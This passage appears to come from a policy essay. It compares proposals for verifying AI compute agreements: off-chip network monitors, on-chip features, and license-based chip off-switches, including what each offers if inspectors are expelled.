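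Naci Cankaya argues for avoiding on-chip mechanisms altogether in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft that invites criticism. Cankaya recommends giving very low priority to processors that two rival powers would both have to trust. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades on mutually trusted electronics and, by this account, succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya's alternative relies on network monitors similar to the Secure Gateway Device. Governments could build them from existing components and install them within weeks or months, at less than 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 percent.

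Baker and colleagues also see advantages in separating verification hardware from AI hardware, since a flaw in an on-chip feature could require replacing millions of accelerators. But they leave open the later use of on-chip features, which offer the clearest view of what a chip computes. Governments could develop these over a longer period while relying on other methods in the meantime.

The positions differ most on what should happen if an agreement breaks down. If a government expels the inspectors, external monitors stop providing evidence, but the government's accelerators keep working. Chips with Petrie's off-switch would stop when their licenses ran out. The off-switch is therefore a stronger guarantee, but a government has good reason to refuse it because whoever issues the licenses could shut down its data centers. Baker and colleagues describe a compromise in which the country under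 inspection issues its own licenses and the inspectors can see each one but not block it. The licenses would reveal hidden clusters but would no longer stop a government that had decided to leave the agreement.
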